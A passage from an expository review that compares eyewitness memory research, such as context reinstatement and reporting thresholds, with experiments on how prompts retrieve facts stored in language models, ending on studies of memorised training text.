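The results for errors were more consistent. In all three experiments, people who reinstated the context made fewer mistakes than the control group, and an equal or slightly higher proportion of the details they gave were correct. None of the differences in errors was statistically reliable, but the experiments give no sign that picturing the scene leads people to invent things.

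For *Back to basics* (2002), Rebecca Milne and Ray Bull showed a video of an accident to 125 people: undergraduates, children of eight or nine, and children of five or six. In an interview two days later, each person received either one of the four instructions, context reinstatement and "report everything" together, or only a request to try again. None of the four instructions alone did better than "try again". But people who received the combination recalled reliably more correct details than those who received a single instruction, and this held across the age groups.

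The combination may work because the two instructions act at different points. Picturing the scene may bring back a detail that the witness would otherwise leave out as trivial, and "report everything" prompts the witness to mention it. Asking someone to report everything will not help much if nothing further has come to mind. Milne and Bull's result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, since two instructions also take longer to follow than one and may suggest to the witness that the interviewer expects more.

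Component studies give context reinstatement weaker support than researchers often suggest when they call it the most effective part of the cognitive interview, as Wheeler and Gabbert (2017) do in their review, *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*. In one experiment with a five-minute delay, the instruction gave a gain of about a third over a plain request to recall. It gave no measurable gain over encouragement to try again or try harder. Its best result after a realistic delay came when it was combined with "report everything", so we can't tell how much each instruction contributed.

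### Cues from the witness and cues from the interviewer

One reason for the disappointing results may be that the interviewer chooses what the witness thinks about. Under the encoding specificity principle, a cue has to match what the witness encoded to work. An interviewer who wasn't there can only go through a standard list of prompts, and a witness who was staring at a gun may have encoded nothing about the furniture.

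Wheeler and Gabbert argue that people should recall more with cues they make up themselves than with cues from someone else. In experiments by Timo Mäntylä and colleagues, people thought up three cues for each word in a list of up to 600. When they saw those cues again in an immediate test, they recalled about 90% of the words, compared with about 17% when someone else had made up the three cues. With a single cue, they recalled 50 to 60% if it was their own and about 5% if it was not.

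These people had made up their cues while looking at the words, so the cues were part of what they encoded. A witness can only make up cues at the interview, from whatever is still accessible in memory. The advantage also shrank considerably as the delay before the test grew longer. The figures therefore can't be used to predict how much a witness will gain, but they do show that one person's cues may mean little to another.

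Another experiment that Wheeler and Gabbert review suggests why. People wrote cues for 60 words, for either themselves or someone else to use later. The cues they wrote for themselves drew on private knowledge and helped others less than cues written with another person in mind. Cues written for others relied on common associations, which do little to prevent errors. When people recalled the wrong word, it tended to be one strongly associated with the cue, as if they couldn't remember the right word and had guessed from the cue.

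Dando's *Drawing to Remember* tested a way for witnesses to find their own cues. Two actors interrupted a public talk, and 48 hours later 51 audience members, all over 65, described what had happened. Some first drew whatever reminded them of the event, some followed the interviewer's spoken instructions to reinstate the context, and some went straight to recall. As Dando had predicted, those who sketched recalled more correct details and fewer inaccurate ones. They also described each item aloud as they drew it, so they had in effect begun rehearsing their account before the interviewer asked for it.

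*Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode* (Dando, Dando and colleagues, 2026) added a method for witnesses who can't draw or would be embarrassed to. The interviewer asks the witness to think back to the event and say the first word that comes to mind, and repeats this several times before asking for the full account. A language model can do something comparable by writing out related facts before it answers.

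The 149 participants, aged 20 to 41, watched a 56-second film of a shop robbery and were interviewed 48 hours later. One group sketched, one said words aloud, and one followed the interviewer's instructions to picture the scene, with five-second pauses. All participants were asked to report everything, not to guess, and to say if they could not remember.

| Source of the cues | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations | Output accuracy, from these averages |
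|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness's own sketch | 25.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 91% |
| Witness's own words | 22.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 88% |
| Interviewer's instructions | 20.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 84% |

Witnesses who sketched recalled 26% more correct details than the group guided by the interviewer, and those who said words aloud recalled 11% more. Errors and confabulations together were 34% lower with sketching and 22% lower with saying words, or about one fewer wrong detail per witness. Saying words mostly reduced misdescriptions and barely changed confabulation, while sketching cut confabulation by nearly half.

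The advantage appeared in the free account at the start. When the interviewers then asked about each topic the witness had raised, the groups no longer differed reliably in how much they added. The witnesses also did not seem to notice how well they had done, since all three groups gave almost identical ratings when Dando and colleagues asked how confident they were that their memories were correct.

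The groups differed in more than the origin of the cues. Participants who sketched could draw for as long as they liked and look at the sketch while they talked, whereas the interviewer set the pace for those who pictured the scene. Those who pictured the scene also rated the instructions as harder to follow and found it harder to remember the event. Holding a picture in mind while listening for the next instruction takes attention, and this burden, rather than a poor match between the interviewer's cues and the witness's memory, may explain some of the gap between the groups.

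Every group in the 2026 experiment reinstated the context in some way, so the experiment can show how the three methods rank against each other, but not whether any of them works better than simply asking the witness what happened. The same figures could have come out whether the interviewer-led instructions helped less than the other methods, had no effect, or hindered recall.

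## More memories, or a lower threshold for reporting them

A witness who gives more correct details after picturing a crime scene may have remembered more of it, or may have had those details in mind already and become more willing to mention them. In the second case, the interview has lowered the witness's reporting threshold, which is how sure someone must be to give an answer instead of abstaining. A lower threshold brings out more correct details, because people hold back some things they remember correctly, but it also brings out more errors. An interviewer could get much the same result by encouraging the witness to guess.

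### How people decide what to report

According to Koriat and Goldsmith, a person answering from memory retrieves a best candidate, estimates how likely it is to be right, and reports it if the estimate reaches a threshold that depends on the stakes. If a correct answer earns one shekel and a wrong answer costs ten, reporting an answer that has a probability *p* of being right earns money on average only when *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 91%. If a wrong answer costs one shekel, *p* only has to be above 50%.

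Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose confidence ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and are accurate, so that 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. The table applies their simulation to 110 questions, with ten answers at each of eleven confidence levels.

| Reporting threshold | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Output accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 75% |
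| None (must answer everything) | 55 | 55 | 50% |

This person's memory is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% more than doubles the number of correct answers, so a researcher who counted only correct answers would think that memory had improved. Removing the threshold adds 10 more correct answers and 40 wrong ones.

Koriat and Goldsmith then gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence. In the second they could abstain, with money at stake. Students who had to produce their own answers, instead of choosing from a list, got about 47% right in the first round. In the second round, 76% of the answers they gave were right when a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and 88% were right when it cost ten times as much.

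Only about 1% of the answers changed between rounds, so the students became more accurate by leaving out doubtful answers rather than by finding better ones. A simple threshold on their confidence ratings accounted for 92% of their decisions to answer or abstain.

This strategy works only if people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In a second experiment, 30 students answered ordinary questions mixed with misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Permission to abstain raised accuracy from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the misleading ones. The students needed at least 50% to avoid losing money. Their thresholds were about equally strict for both sets, but on the misleading questions their confidence was almost unrelated to whether their answers were right.

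Errors can therefore increase without any change in the threshold, if something raises confidence in wrong answers. Koriat and Goldsmith mention a 1993 experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people who had seen possible answers in advance became more confident in those answers, whether right or wrong. A restored context could have a similar effect.

People can also protect their accuracy by being vague, as *The strategic regulation of memory reporting* points out. A witness who is unsure whether a coat was navy or black can say that it was dark. If an interview leads the witness to say "navy" instead, the witness takes a greater risk of being wrong, even if the number of details stays the same.

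### Sensitivity and criterion

In a recognition test, people see a mixture of old and new items and say which ones they saw before. Researchers can then use signal detection theory to separate memory from the threshold for reporting it. They need the hit rate *H*, the share of old items that the person calls old, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of new items that the person calls old.

The theory assumes that old items feel more familiar on average than new ones, and that the person says "old" whenever the feeling passes a cutoff. In the simplest version, the familiarity of each group of items follows a bell curve of the same width. Two formulas then describe the person's performance:

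d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and measures how well the person can tell old items from new. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A lower c means the person says "old" more readily.

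The table shows two ways a person's hit rate could rise from 0.70 to 0.80, starting from a false alarm rate of 0.20. The last column is based on equal numbers of old and new items, with each "old" response counted as an answer given.

| | H | F | d' | c | Output accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 78% |
| Looser criterion | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 73% |
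| Better memory | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.00 | 80% |

The last two rows have the same hit rate, so telling them apart requires the false-alarm rate. In the second row, the person recognises ten more old items in every hundred but also accepts ten more new ones, so sensitivity stays the same. In the third row, the person recognises the extra old items without additional false alarms. Here c also changes because the midpoint between the curves shifts as they move apart, even though the person is no readier to accept new items.

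These formulas do not work for an interview, because a false alarm rate needs a fixed set of new items that the person could wrongly accept, and a witness could give any number of wrong details. Koriat and Goldsmith add that d' does not separate memory from the ability to judge one's own memory. The two can differ in a free account, since a witness who remembers very little may know exactly which details to trust.

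Koriat and Goldsmith instead propose the method they used with the students, in which people must answer every question in one round and may abstain in another. The compulsory round shows what people can retrieve, because their threshold for reporting no longer affects their score, although lucky guesses still count as correct.

Higham used this method in an experiment like Thomson and Tulving's. When people had to answer every item, changing the cue did not affect their scores, so Higham doubted that it affected retrieval. *Encoding specificity manipulations do affect retrieval from memory* argues that the original design confounded several factors. In its three experiments, which used a different design, the cue did affect scores when answers were compulsory. This is good evidence that a matching cue can improve access itself.

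### Familiar surroundings and false recognition

Restoring a context can improve memory or only make items seem more familiar, depending on how people encoded the context. Murnane, Phelps and Malmberg (1999), in *Context-Dependent Recognition Memory*, proposed that when people encode a context separately from an item, restoring the context makes any item shown in it seem more familiar. This increases both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity may not change. If people instead combine the item and its context into a single memory, restoring the context helps them tell old items from new ones. The experiments supported both predictions.

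Szőllősi, Pajkossy and colleagues (2023), in *Litmus test of rich episodic representations*, tested how closely contexts have to match. Participants saw pictures of objects, each against its own background scene. In a surprise test, they saw either the same objects or similar ones, against either the original scenes or similar ones. The original scenes helped people recognise the original objects, but also led people to mistake more of the similar objects for the originals.

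*The Dark Side of Context*, an earlier set of experiments, found the same increase in both correct and false recognition when an object appeared at test with its original scene rather than one that had been paired with another object. The increase occurred in both immediate and delayed tests. Participants kept accepting look-alikes with high confidence even after the experimenters warned them about the effect.

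If the familiar scene only made people less careful, the warnings should have made them more careful again. It seems more likely that the scene made the look-alike itself feel familiar. The signal detection formulas cannot separate the two explanations, because adding the same amount of familiarity to every item changes the hit and false alarm rates exactly as lowering the cutoff does. In practice, telling people not to guess may do little to prevent errors that don't feel like guesses.

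A cue can also make people more willing to answer without giving them any new information. Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues (2013), in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks*, asked students to rate how pleasant each word in a long list was. The students then learned word pairs, and half of the cue words came from this list. In the test, they saw each cue and either chose its partner from three words or said that they didn't know.

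In one of these experiments, students said "don't know" to 29% of the cues they had rated earlier and 35% of the others. They chose the right word for 58% of the rated cues and 54% of the others, but output accuracy was slightly lower for the rated cues, at 81% compared with 83%. Rating a cue makes it more familiar, but earlier research had found that this does not help people retrieve or recognise its partner. The rise in correct answers therefore probably came from students answering more often rather than remembering more.

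Context can also make people more confident in memories that are correct. In *When Confidence Reveals More Than Recognition Performance Does* (2024), Zaborowska, Kuhlmann and colleagues showed people words over photographs, using either a different photograph for each word or one photograph for 24 words. All the photographs in the test were familiar, but some appeared with their original words and others had been swapped. When a word reappeared with a photograph that no other word had shared, people were more confident in correctly recognising it, even in experiments where they did not reliably recognise more words. Photographs that many words had shared did not increase confidence in this way.

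If the same happened in an interview, a distinctive context would lift some correct memories over the threshold without making the witness less careful. But Zaborowska and colleagues compared confidence only for correct recognitions of old words, so confidence in errors may also have increased. The wider evidence on distinctive contexts in recognition is also mixed, since Ensor, Surprenant and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit for contexts that many items shared.

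### An interview without an interviewer

Research on the Self-Administered Interview gives the clearest sign that witnesses lower their threshold for reporting memories. Police use this written questionnaire when there are too many witnesses to interview promptly. It includes the instructions to reinstate the context and report everything, a request to sketch the scene, and prompts for details the witness might not have thought to mention.

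*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Self-Administered Interview* (Horry, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) compared accounts given using this questionnaire with others that witnesses gave soon after the event, mostly by writing down what they remembered. In 17 comparisons, people who used the questionnaire reported more correct details (by 0.99 standard deviations) and more incorrect ones (by 0.75). Their accuracy was lower by 0.23 standard deviations, or about two percentage points.

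Horry and colleagues suggest that people reported more correct and incorrect details because they lowered their threshold for reporting. But people with an unchanged threshold would also report more of both if the questionnaire brought more details to mind and these were as reliable as the rest. The lower accuracy is better evidence of a lower threshold, because people who lower their threshold add the details they were least sure of.

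On average, people who used the questionnaire gave about 23 more correct details and three more incorrect ones than those who only wrote an account, so roughly 87% of the additional details were correct. Details that people had been too unsure of to report could be this accurate if their threshold was strict to begin with. In Koriat and Goldsmith's simulation, lowering a threshold from 90% to 80% adds answers that are right 80% of the time. The 89% accuracy of the additional details in the Los Angeles experiment does not rule out a lower threshold either.

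Both figures rule out indiscriminate guessing. When Koriat and Goldsmith's students had to answer every question, they gave about nine more correct answers and about 42 more wrong ones per hundred questions than when they could abstain at equal stakes.

Much of the questionnaire's benefit may come from asking about topics that witnesses would otherwise skip, rather than from restoring context. In the three comparisons where the control group also answered structured questions, the gain in correct details was only 0.21 standard deviations and was not reliable, though three comparisons are too few to settle the matter.

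Horry and colleagues also found that witnesses who had completed the questionnaire soon after the event gave more correct details in a second, later account than those who had not, by 0.56 standard deviations, and their accuracy was about three percentage points higher. Both groups gave this second account in the same format. A lower threshold would not normally improve accuracy, so the questionnaire seems to have helped preserve the memories themselves. But about half of the control groups had made no early attempt to recall the event, so practice at recalling it could explain the benefit without any special role for context.

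### Screenshots as cues

A cue may encourage confabulation when it shows part of what the person is supposed to remember. In *Using Virtual Reality to Provide Health Care Information* (2011), Hall, Conboy-Hill and Taylor invited 20 adults with intellectual disabilities to explore a virtual hospital, where they could have their blood pressure taken or lie on an operating table. A week later, a clinical psychologist gave them a modified cognitive interview. The participants first described the visit in their own words and answered non-leading questions, then looked at screenshots of the hospital and answered more questions.

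Both parts of the interview produced some accurate memories and some made-up ones. Participants confabulated more when they looked at the screenshots, and some "remembered" things about parts of the hospital they had not visited. Hall and colleagues noted that the invented details often came from participants' own experiences of medical treatment, and concluded that the interview procedure needed revision.

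The study gives only weak evidence that the screenshots caused these inventions. It was small and mainly qualitative, and Hall and colleagues do not report how many confabulated details each part of the interview produced. The screenshots always came second, when participants had already reported what they could most easily remember and were answering further questions. No group answered the same questions without screenshots. Hall and colleagues also mention that people with intellectual disabilities tend to agree with what others suggest to them, so the results may not apply to other witnesses.

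Even so, the result is a reason to distinguish a screenshot from an instruction to picture the scene. Someone who sees a picture of an operating theatre can describe what usually happens there without having visited it, much as Tulving and Pearlstone's students could guess words from a category name.

### What the interview results suggest

The main results on the cognitive interview are consistent with witnesses retrieving more memories, although the small rise in errors means they may also have had a slightly lower threshold for reporting them. If witnesses had simply guessed more, accuracy should have fallen, but in the 1999 meta-analysis it was slightly higher than in standard interviews.

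Witnesses who sketched gave more correct details and fewer wrong ones than witnesses who were given the interviewer's instructions. This is harder to explain by a change in the reporting threshold, because a lower threshold would have added errors and a higher one would have removed correct details. Sketching must have helped the witnesses retrieve more, judge their memories better, or both.

Context reinstatement by itself gave less consistent results. In Geiselman and colleagues' experiment with written accounts, correct details rose and errors fell slightly, which fits better access to memories. In Memon and colleagues' experiments, people who pictured the scene gave fewer correct details and made fewer errors than people told to try harder. If this difference was not due to chance, they were more cautious or said less. Neither set of experiments suggests that the instruction alone lowers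 the threshold for reporting a memory.

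## How a prompt reaches a fact stored in a model

When a language model omits a fact, researchers can check more directly than with a human witness whether the fact is still stored. They can teach the model invented facts, ask for them in different ways, and alter its internal state while it computes an answer. These experiments show that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it, sometimes only because the request ends in a colon.

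### From the prompt to the next word

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most of today's language models use. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers that each add something to them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position of the prompt into a probability for every possible next token. Anything in the prompt that affects the answer has to reach that final vector.

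Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. The model computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that add up to 100%, and sums the values in proportion to their weights:

weight on a token = exp(query · key ÷ √*d*) ÷ sum of the same expression over all the tokens

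output = sum of (weight × value) over all the tokens

The dot in "query · key" is a multiplication that gives a larger result when the two vectors are more alike, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector. For example, in the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the query at "by" might score 3 against the key at "Music" and 1 against the keys at the other four words. "Music" would then get about 65% of the weight and the others about 9% each, so most of the information reaching the final position would come from "Music".

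The second part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) explains its role with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". The word "basketball" isn't in the prompt, so the model must get it from its weights. Attention first brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and a feed-forward layer combines the two into a representation of this person. That representation then triggers whatever the weights associate with it, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Beckmann points out that training can form wrong associations, which the model retrieves in the same way.

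Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They blocked attention between chosen positions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. When the final position could not attend to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability fell by up to 60%. When it could not attend to the other words, it fell by 35 to 45%, and these words mattered in earlier layers. They concluded that recall takes three steps:

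1. Early layers add many facts associated with the subject to the vector at the subject's last word.
2. Attention carries the relation, here ownership, to the final position.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick out the matching fact.

Nearly half of the 50 words ranked highest by the subject's vector in the upper layers also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Naming a subject therefore brings up many associated words at once, and the model has to use the rest of the prompt to select among them. A model that names James Grant as the bassist of Love and Money may have retrieved the band's members and then selected the wrong one.

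The roles of feed-forward and attention layers in recalling facts vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found that feed-forward layers contributed most to the early stage of recall in GPT-style models, but attention layers contributed more in models based on Qwen, a Chinese family of open models.

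Feed-forward layers also have keys and values, but unlike those in attention, they are fixed once training ends. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 of these keys from a model trained on Wikipedia text and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students read these texts and found a recurring pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were often just a shared last word, such as "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often a shared topic, such as television shows.

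Removing the last word of a text changed the keys' activation more than removing the first word did. A single key rarely corresponds to a stored fact. A typical text activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's combined prediction differed from the prediction of every individual key.

### The same fact under different request forms

Jang and colleagues wanted to separate learning a fact from learning to retrieve it through a particular request form, meaning the request's wording and layout. They invented 2,000 countries and their capitals, and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages.

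In the first stage, one copy read 1,000 of the capitals only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other copy read the same facts in five forms, including a question, a command and a label ("Capital of A: B."). In the second stage, both copies read each of the remaining 1,000 capitals about eleven times, always as a statement. Jang and colleagues then asked for 300 of the second-stage capitals in eight forms of request. The table shows the share each copy got right, averaged over eight training runs.

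| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

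The second stage was identical for both copies, so the gap between 0.0% and 97.7% must come from the first stage. When Jang and colleagues gave the statement-only copy more practice on the facts by making the second stage four times as long, it still got none of the list requests right.

The first stage helped even when what it taught was false. The model got 64% of the list requests right after learning labels that paired each country with another country's capital, and 90% after learning about currencies instead of capitals. But what it learned was quite narrow. The list request differs from the first-stage label only by a hyphen. Two requests that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with the first-stage forms, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved far less.

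Jang and colleagues then tested how much of the training sentence a request had to repeat. They gave the statement-only copy 16 requests that repeated different numbers of the words just before the answer.

| Final words repeated | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For X, the capital is | 2% |
| 2 | The capital in X is | 42% |
| 3 | The main city of X is | 59% |
| 4 | So the capital of X is | 97% |

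The number of matching words only partly explains success, because requests with the same number of matching words could have very different success rates. Among the requests that repeated two words, "The capital in X is" succeeded 89% of the time and "The chief city in X is" only 9%. The word "capital" was evidently an important part of the cue.

Text further from the answer made little difference. When the researchers placed the same unrelated 30-token passage before every request, the statement-only copy still got 0% of the list requests right and stayed near 100% on the original wording. Surrounding text could still be a useful cue in other settings. This passage had nothing to do with the facts, and in training the statements had been scattered among unrelated Wikipedia sentences, so there was no meaningful context to restore.

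### Changing the state before the answer

To find out why the final words matter, Jang and colleagues swapped the vector at the final position partway through the model, which they call the context state, between prompts. They gave the statement-only copy a list request and replaced its context state with the one produced by the original statement wording, without altering anything else in the computation. Accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Putting the list request's state into a statement request cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Inserting a random vector of the same size restored none of the lost accuracy.

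The new state usually worked even when it could not have supplied the right capital. A state from a request about a different country restored 95.1% of the answers, and one from a request about a currency restored 94.6%. The model must have retrieved the capital from its weights, using the country's name in the prompt.

A single adjustment produced much of the effect. Jang and colleagues calculated the difference between the states that follow "The value of X is" and "The value of X:", two prompts unrelated to capitals. When they added this difference to the state of a list request, the model got 92.1% right.

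In another experiment, the researchers altered the learning instead of the request. While the model read the new capitals as ordinary statements, they shifted its context state towards the states that other request forms produce. They then tested it without any intervention. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts. Recall therefore improved when they made the states at learning and retrieval more alike, whichever of the two they changed, as the encoding specificity principle predicts.

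These experiments are strong evidence that a fact can remain stored in a model even when a prompt fails to retrieve it. The word "is" gives no hint about the answer, unlike the opening of a Wikipedia article, so lucky guesses among 2,000 invented capitals can't explain a rise from 0% to 95%.

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports a similar loss of access in a small model that learned several classification tasks in turn. After an intervention during the fifth task, the model's accuracy in naming the earlier categories fell by 80 to 82 percentage points. Yet a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal states, could still tell those categories apart nearly as well as before.

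A strict scoring rule can count an answer as a forgotten fact because it is in the wrong format or too wordy. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that most failures after further training were of this kind, and that relatively few named the wrong thing. Strict scoring doesn't explain Jang and colleagues' result, because the gap between the statement and list requests was just as clear when they only checked whether the model ranked the right capital first among all 2,000.

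These findings may not carry over to the models people use. The largest models tested had about 1.5 billion parameters, and one of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, already answered 60% of the list requests after training on statements alone. Frontier models handle rewording much better. The test facts also appeared in only one wording, while a widely known fact appears in many.

The experiments also don't show how better access affects confabulation, because the model had no option to abstain and was never asked about countries missing from its training. Ending the prompt with "is" may well lead it to name a capital for those countries too. If so, the change in wording would increase both correct answers about known countries and invented capitals for unknown ones.

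### Prompts as cues to an associative memory

Psychologists and computer scientists have long modelled recall as completing a partial pattern. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the best-known example, the Hopfield network, which stores patterns as low points in a landscape. The network starts at a position set by the cue and moves downhill. If it hasn't stored too many patterns, it will get from an incomplete pattern to the complete one. But it always ends up at some low point, even when the cue fits nothing it has stored.

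*In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) treats a prompt as a retrieval cue and shows that attention can be written as retrieval from a modern Hopfield network. In Zhao's analysis of prompts that include worked examples of a task, adding another example can help or harm. If one example already fits the question well, others that also resemble the question draw weight away from it and can increase the error.

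In Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, context has a separate role. It first makes some memories easier to reach, and the question then selects among them. The target's advantage over its rivals has two parts:

advantage = (question's match with target − best match with a rival) + λ × (context's support for target − most support for a rival)

The number λ sets how much influence context has. For a network with *N* memories, the target is certain to receive a probability of at least *p* if

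advantage ≥ (1 ÷ β) × ln[*p* × (*N* − 1) ÷ (1 − *p*)]

where β sets how sharply the network favours the best match. With 1,000 memories, β = 1 and *p* = 90%, the advantage must be at least 9.1. If the question alone gives an advantage of 6, context has to supply the other 3.1. As in Nairne's account, only context that favours the target over its rivals helps.

Choraria and colleagues tested a simplified version on the open model Llama-3-8B and found that context narrowed the candidates before the question selected one. But much of this evidence concerns worked examples that show a model which task to perform. Listing several countries with their capitals, for example, does not recreate the text from which the model learned the capital of France.

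*Memory Traces* (2024) proposed giving language models the cue tests that Tulving and Michael Watkins had designed for people. One prompt presents an event, and later prompts give different cues for it. This tests how a model uses text that is still in its context. A test of parametric knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its weights alone, would have to present the event during training.

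### Encoding specificity inside attention

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, apply the encoding specificity principle directly to attention. They propose that queries act as retrieval cues, keys as an index to the stored memories, and values as their content. They then distinguish three cases:

| Do the query and key match? | Is the right content there? | Proposed result |
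|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Successful recall |
| No | Yes | Forgetting, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue |
| Yes | No | Hallucination |

People usually call a language model's false statement a "hallucination", and in this case it would be a confabulation. The proposal is attractive because it would explain why a model can confidently invent a detail when the context is familiar. The context would match something in memory, but the wanted detail would be missing.

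Dinh and colleagues tested this with seven open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They paired factual prompts with prompts of the same length that called for a different answer. While a model processed the first prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the second. After the first generated token, the model used its own keys and values again.

With only the keys swapped, the models gave the right answer about 30 to 40% of the time and did not switch to the second prompt's answer. With only the values swapped, they gave the second prompt's answer at least 50% of the time (OLMo 2) and up to 90% (Qwen2.5). With both swapped, every model always gave that answer.

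These results fit the idea that keys help to locate information and values carry it. They are weak evidence about hallucination, because the third case requires content to be missing and the swap supplied other content instead. A model that answers from the swapped content hasn't invented anything. A better test would be to ask the model about something it had never learned and check whether keys and queries still matched strongly. Even then, a strong match might not be enough to produce an invented answer, since other internal signals can suppress abstention.

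In their second experiment, Dinh and colleagues gave each model 512-token passages from well-known books, such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and kept only those for which it reproduced the next 40 tokens in full. They chose 20 keywords per book, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar", and set the keys of these words to zero in selected parts of the attention layers. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random words.

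In every model except the two from the Llama 2 family, disabling the keywords reduced recall more than disabling random words. The difference was largest in OLMo 2, but this was also the only model in which all of the attention layers were altered. These results suggest that distinctive words in a passage help a model continue it from memory.

The support for keywords in particular is less clear. Dinh and colleagues also tried another method's list, which was mostly common words such as "be", "had" and "thought". Disabling these words reduced recall the most, but it also made the generated text worse in general. Common words occur more often, so this list may just have disrupted more of the passage. The experiment also included only passages that the models already recalled perfectly, so it can't show whether adding keywords would recover a forgotten one.

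### Where the training text comes in

The main difficulty with Dinh and colleagues' account is that a model computes its attention keys from the current prompt, while the encoding specificity principle requires a match with something from the time of learning. A match between a query and a key is therefore between two parts of the same prompt, and doesn't show that the prompt resembles anything from training.

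The training text does leave traces in the weights. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) showed that a linear layer, a basic component of transformers, can be rewritten as a memory of everything it processed in training. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, explain the result, which one can put as follows:

output = output of the untrained layer + sum of (similarity of current input to a training input × correction made for that training input)

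Here the training inputs are the keys and the corrections are the values. The more a prompt's representation at the layer resembles that of a training text, the more strongly it retrieves the correction that the text caused. This is much closer to the encoding specificity principle than a match within the prompt is.

A toy example quantifies the prediction that generic context does little for accuracy. Suppose a layer learned from two articles, one about a Glasgow band with Paterson on bass and one about a Manchester band with another bassist. Both articles have the feature "band", and each has its city as a second feature. Each feature that a prompt shares with an article adds 2 points to the score of that article's bassist, and "I don't know" always scores 0. The table converts these scores into probabilities with a softmax.

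| What the prompt restores | Score: Paterson | Score: other bassist | Paterson | Other bassist | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An article about a band | 2 | 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Glasgow | 2 | 0 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| An article about a band, and Glasgow | 4 | 2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

Adding the generic context to "Glasgow" raises the chance of the right answer from 79% to 87%. It also slightly raises the chance of the wrong one and nearly eliminates abstention. Output accuracy, the share of given answers that are correct, stays at 88%.

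Real models have many layers, and the formula applies to each linear layer separately. The vector a prompt produces at a layer must match the one that reached that layer during training, which depended on the weights at that moment as well as on the text. This match can fail, as with Jang and colleagues' list requests, where the context states for the two wordings started out similar but diverged in the later layers.

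A prompt that perfectly recreated an old training text could still fail to bring back the fact, because the model keeps only the total of its training corrections, and later corrections can cancel earlier ones. Gershman and colleagues conclude that linear layers never lose information about their training inputs, although access to it may fail. That is true of the rewritten formula, which lists every correction separately, but not necessarily of the model itself.

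## Giving the model back its source text

If a prompt works by resembling the text from which the model learned, the best cue is that text itself, up to the missing words. Anyone with a copy of the document can give the model this cue, whereas an interviewer can't replay a robbery for a witness and pause it just before the thief gives a name.

### Continuing memorised text

Researchers first used this method to measure how much training text a model could reproduce word for word, because such text may be private or under copyright. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2 produced the first 824 digits of pi when the prompt contained the opening digits of both *e* and pi. The same researchers had found 273 memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with snippets from the internet. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of these passages when given the same snippet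 again, but it reproduced nearly all of them when given everything that had come before the memorised part.

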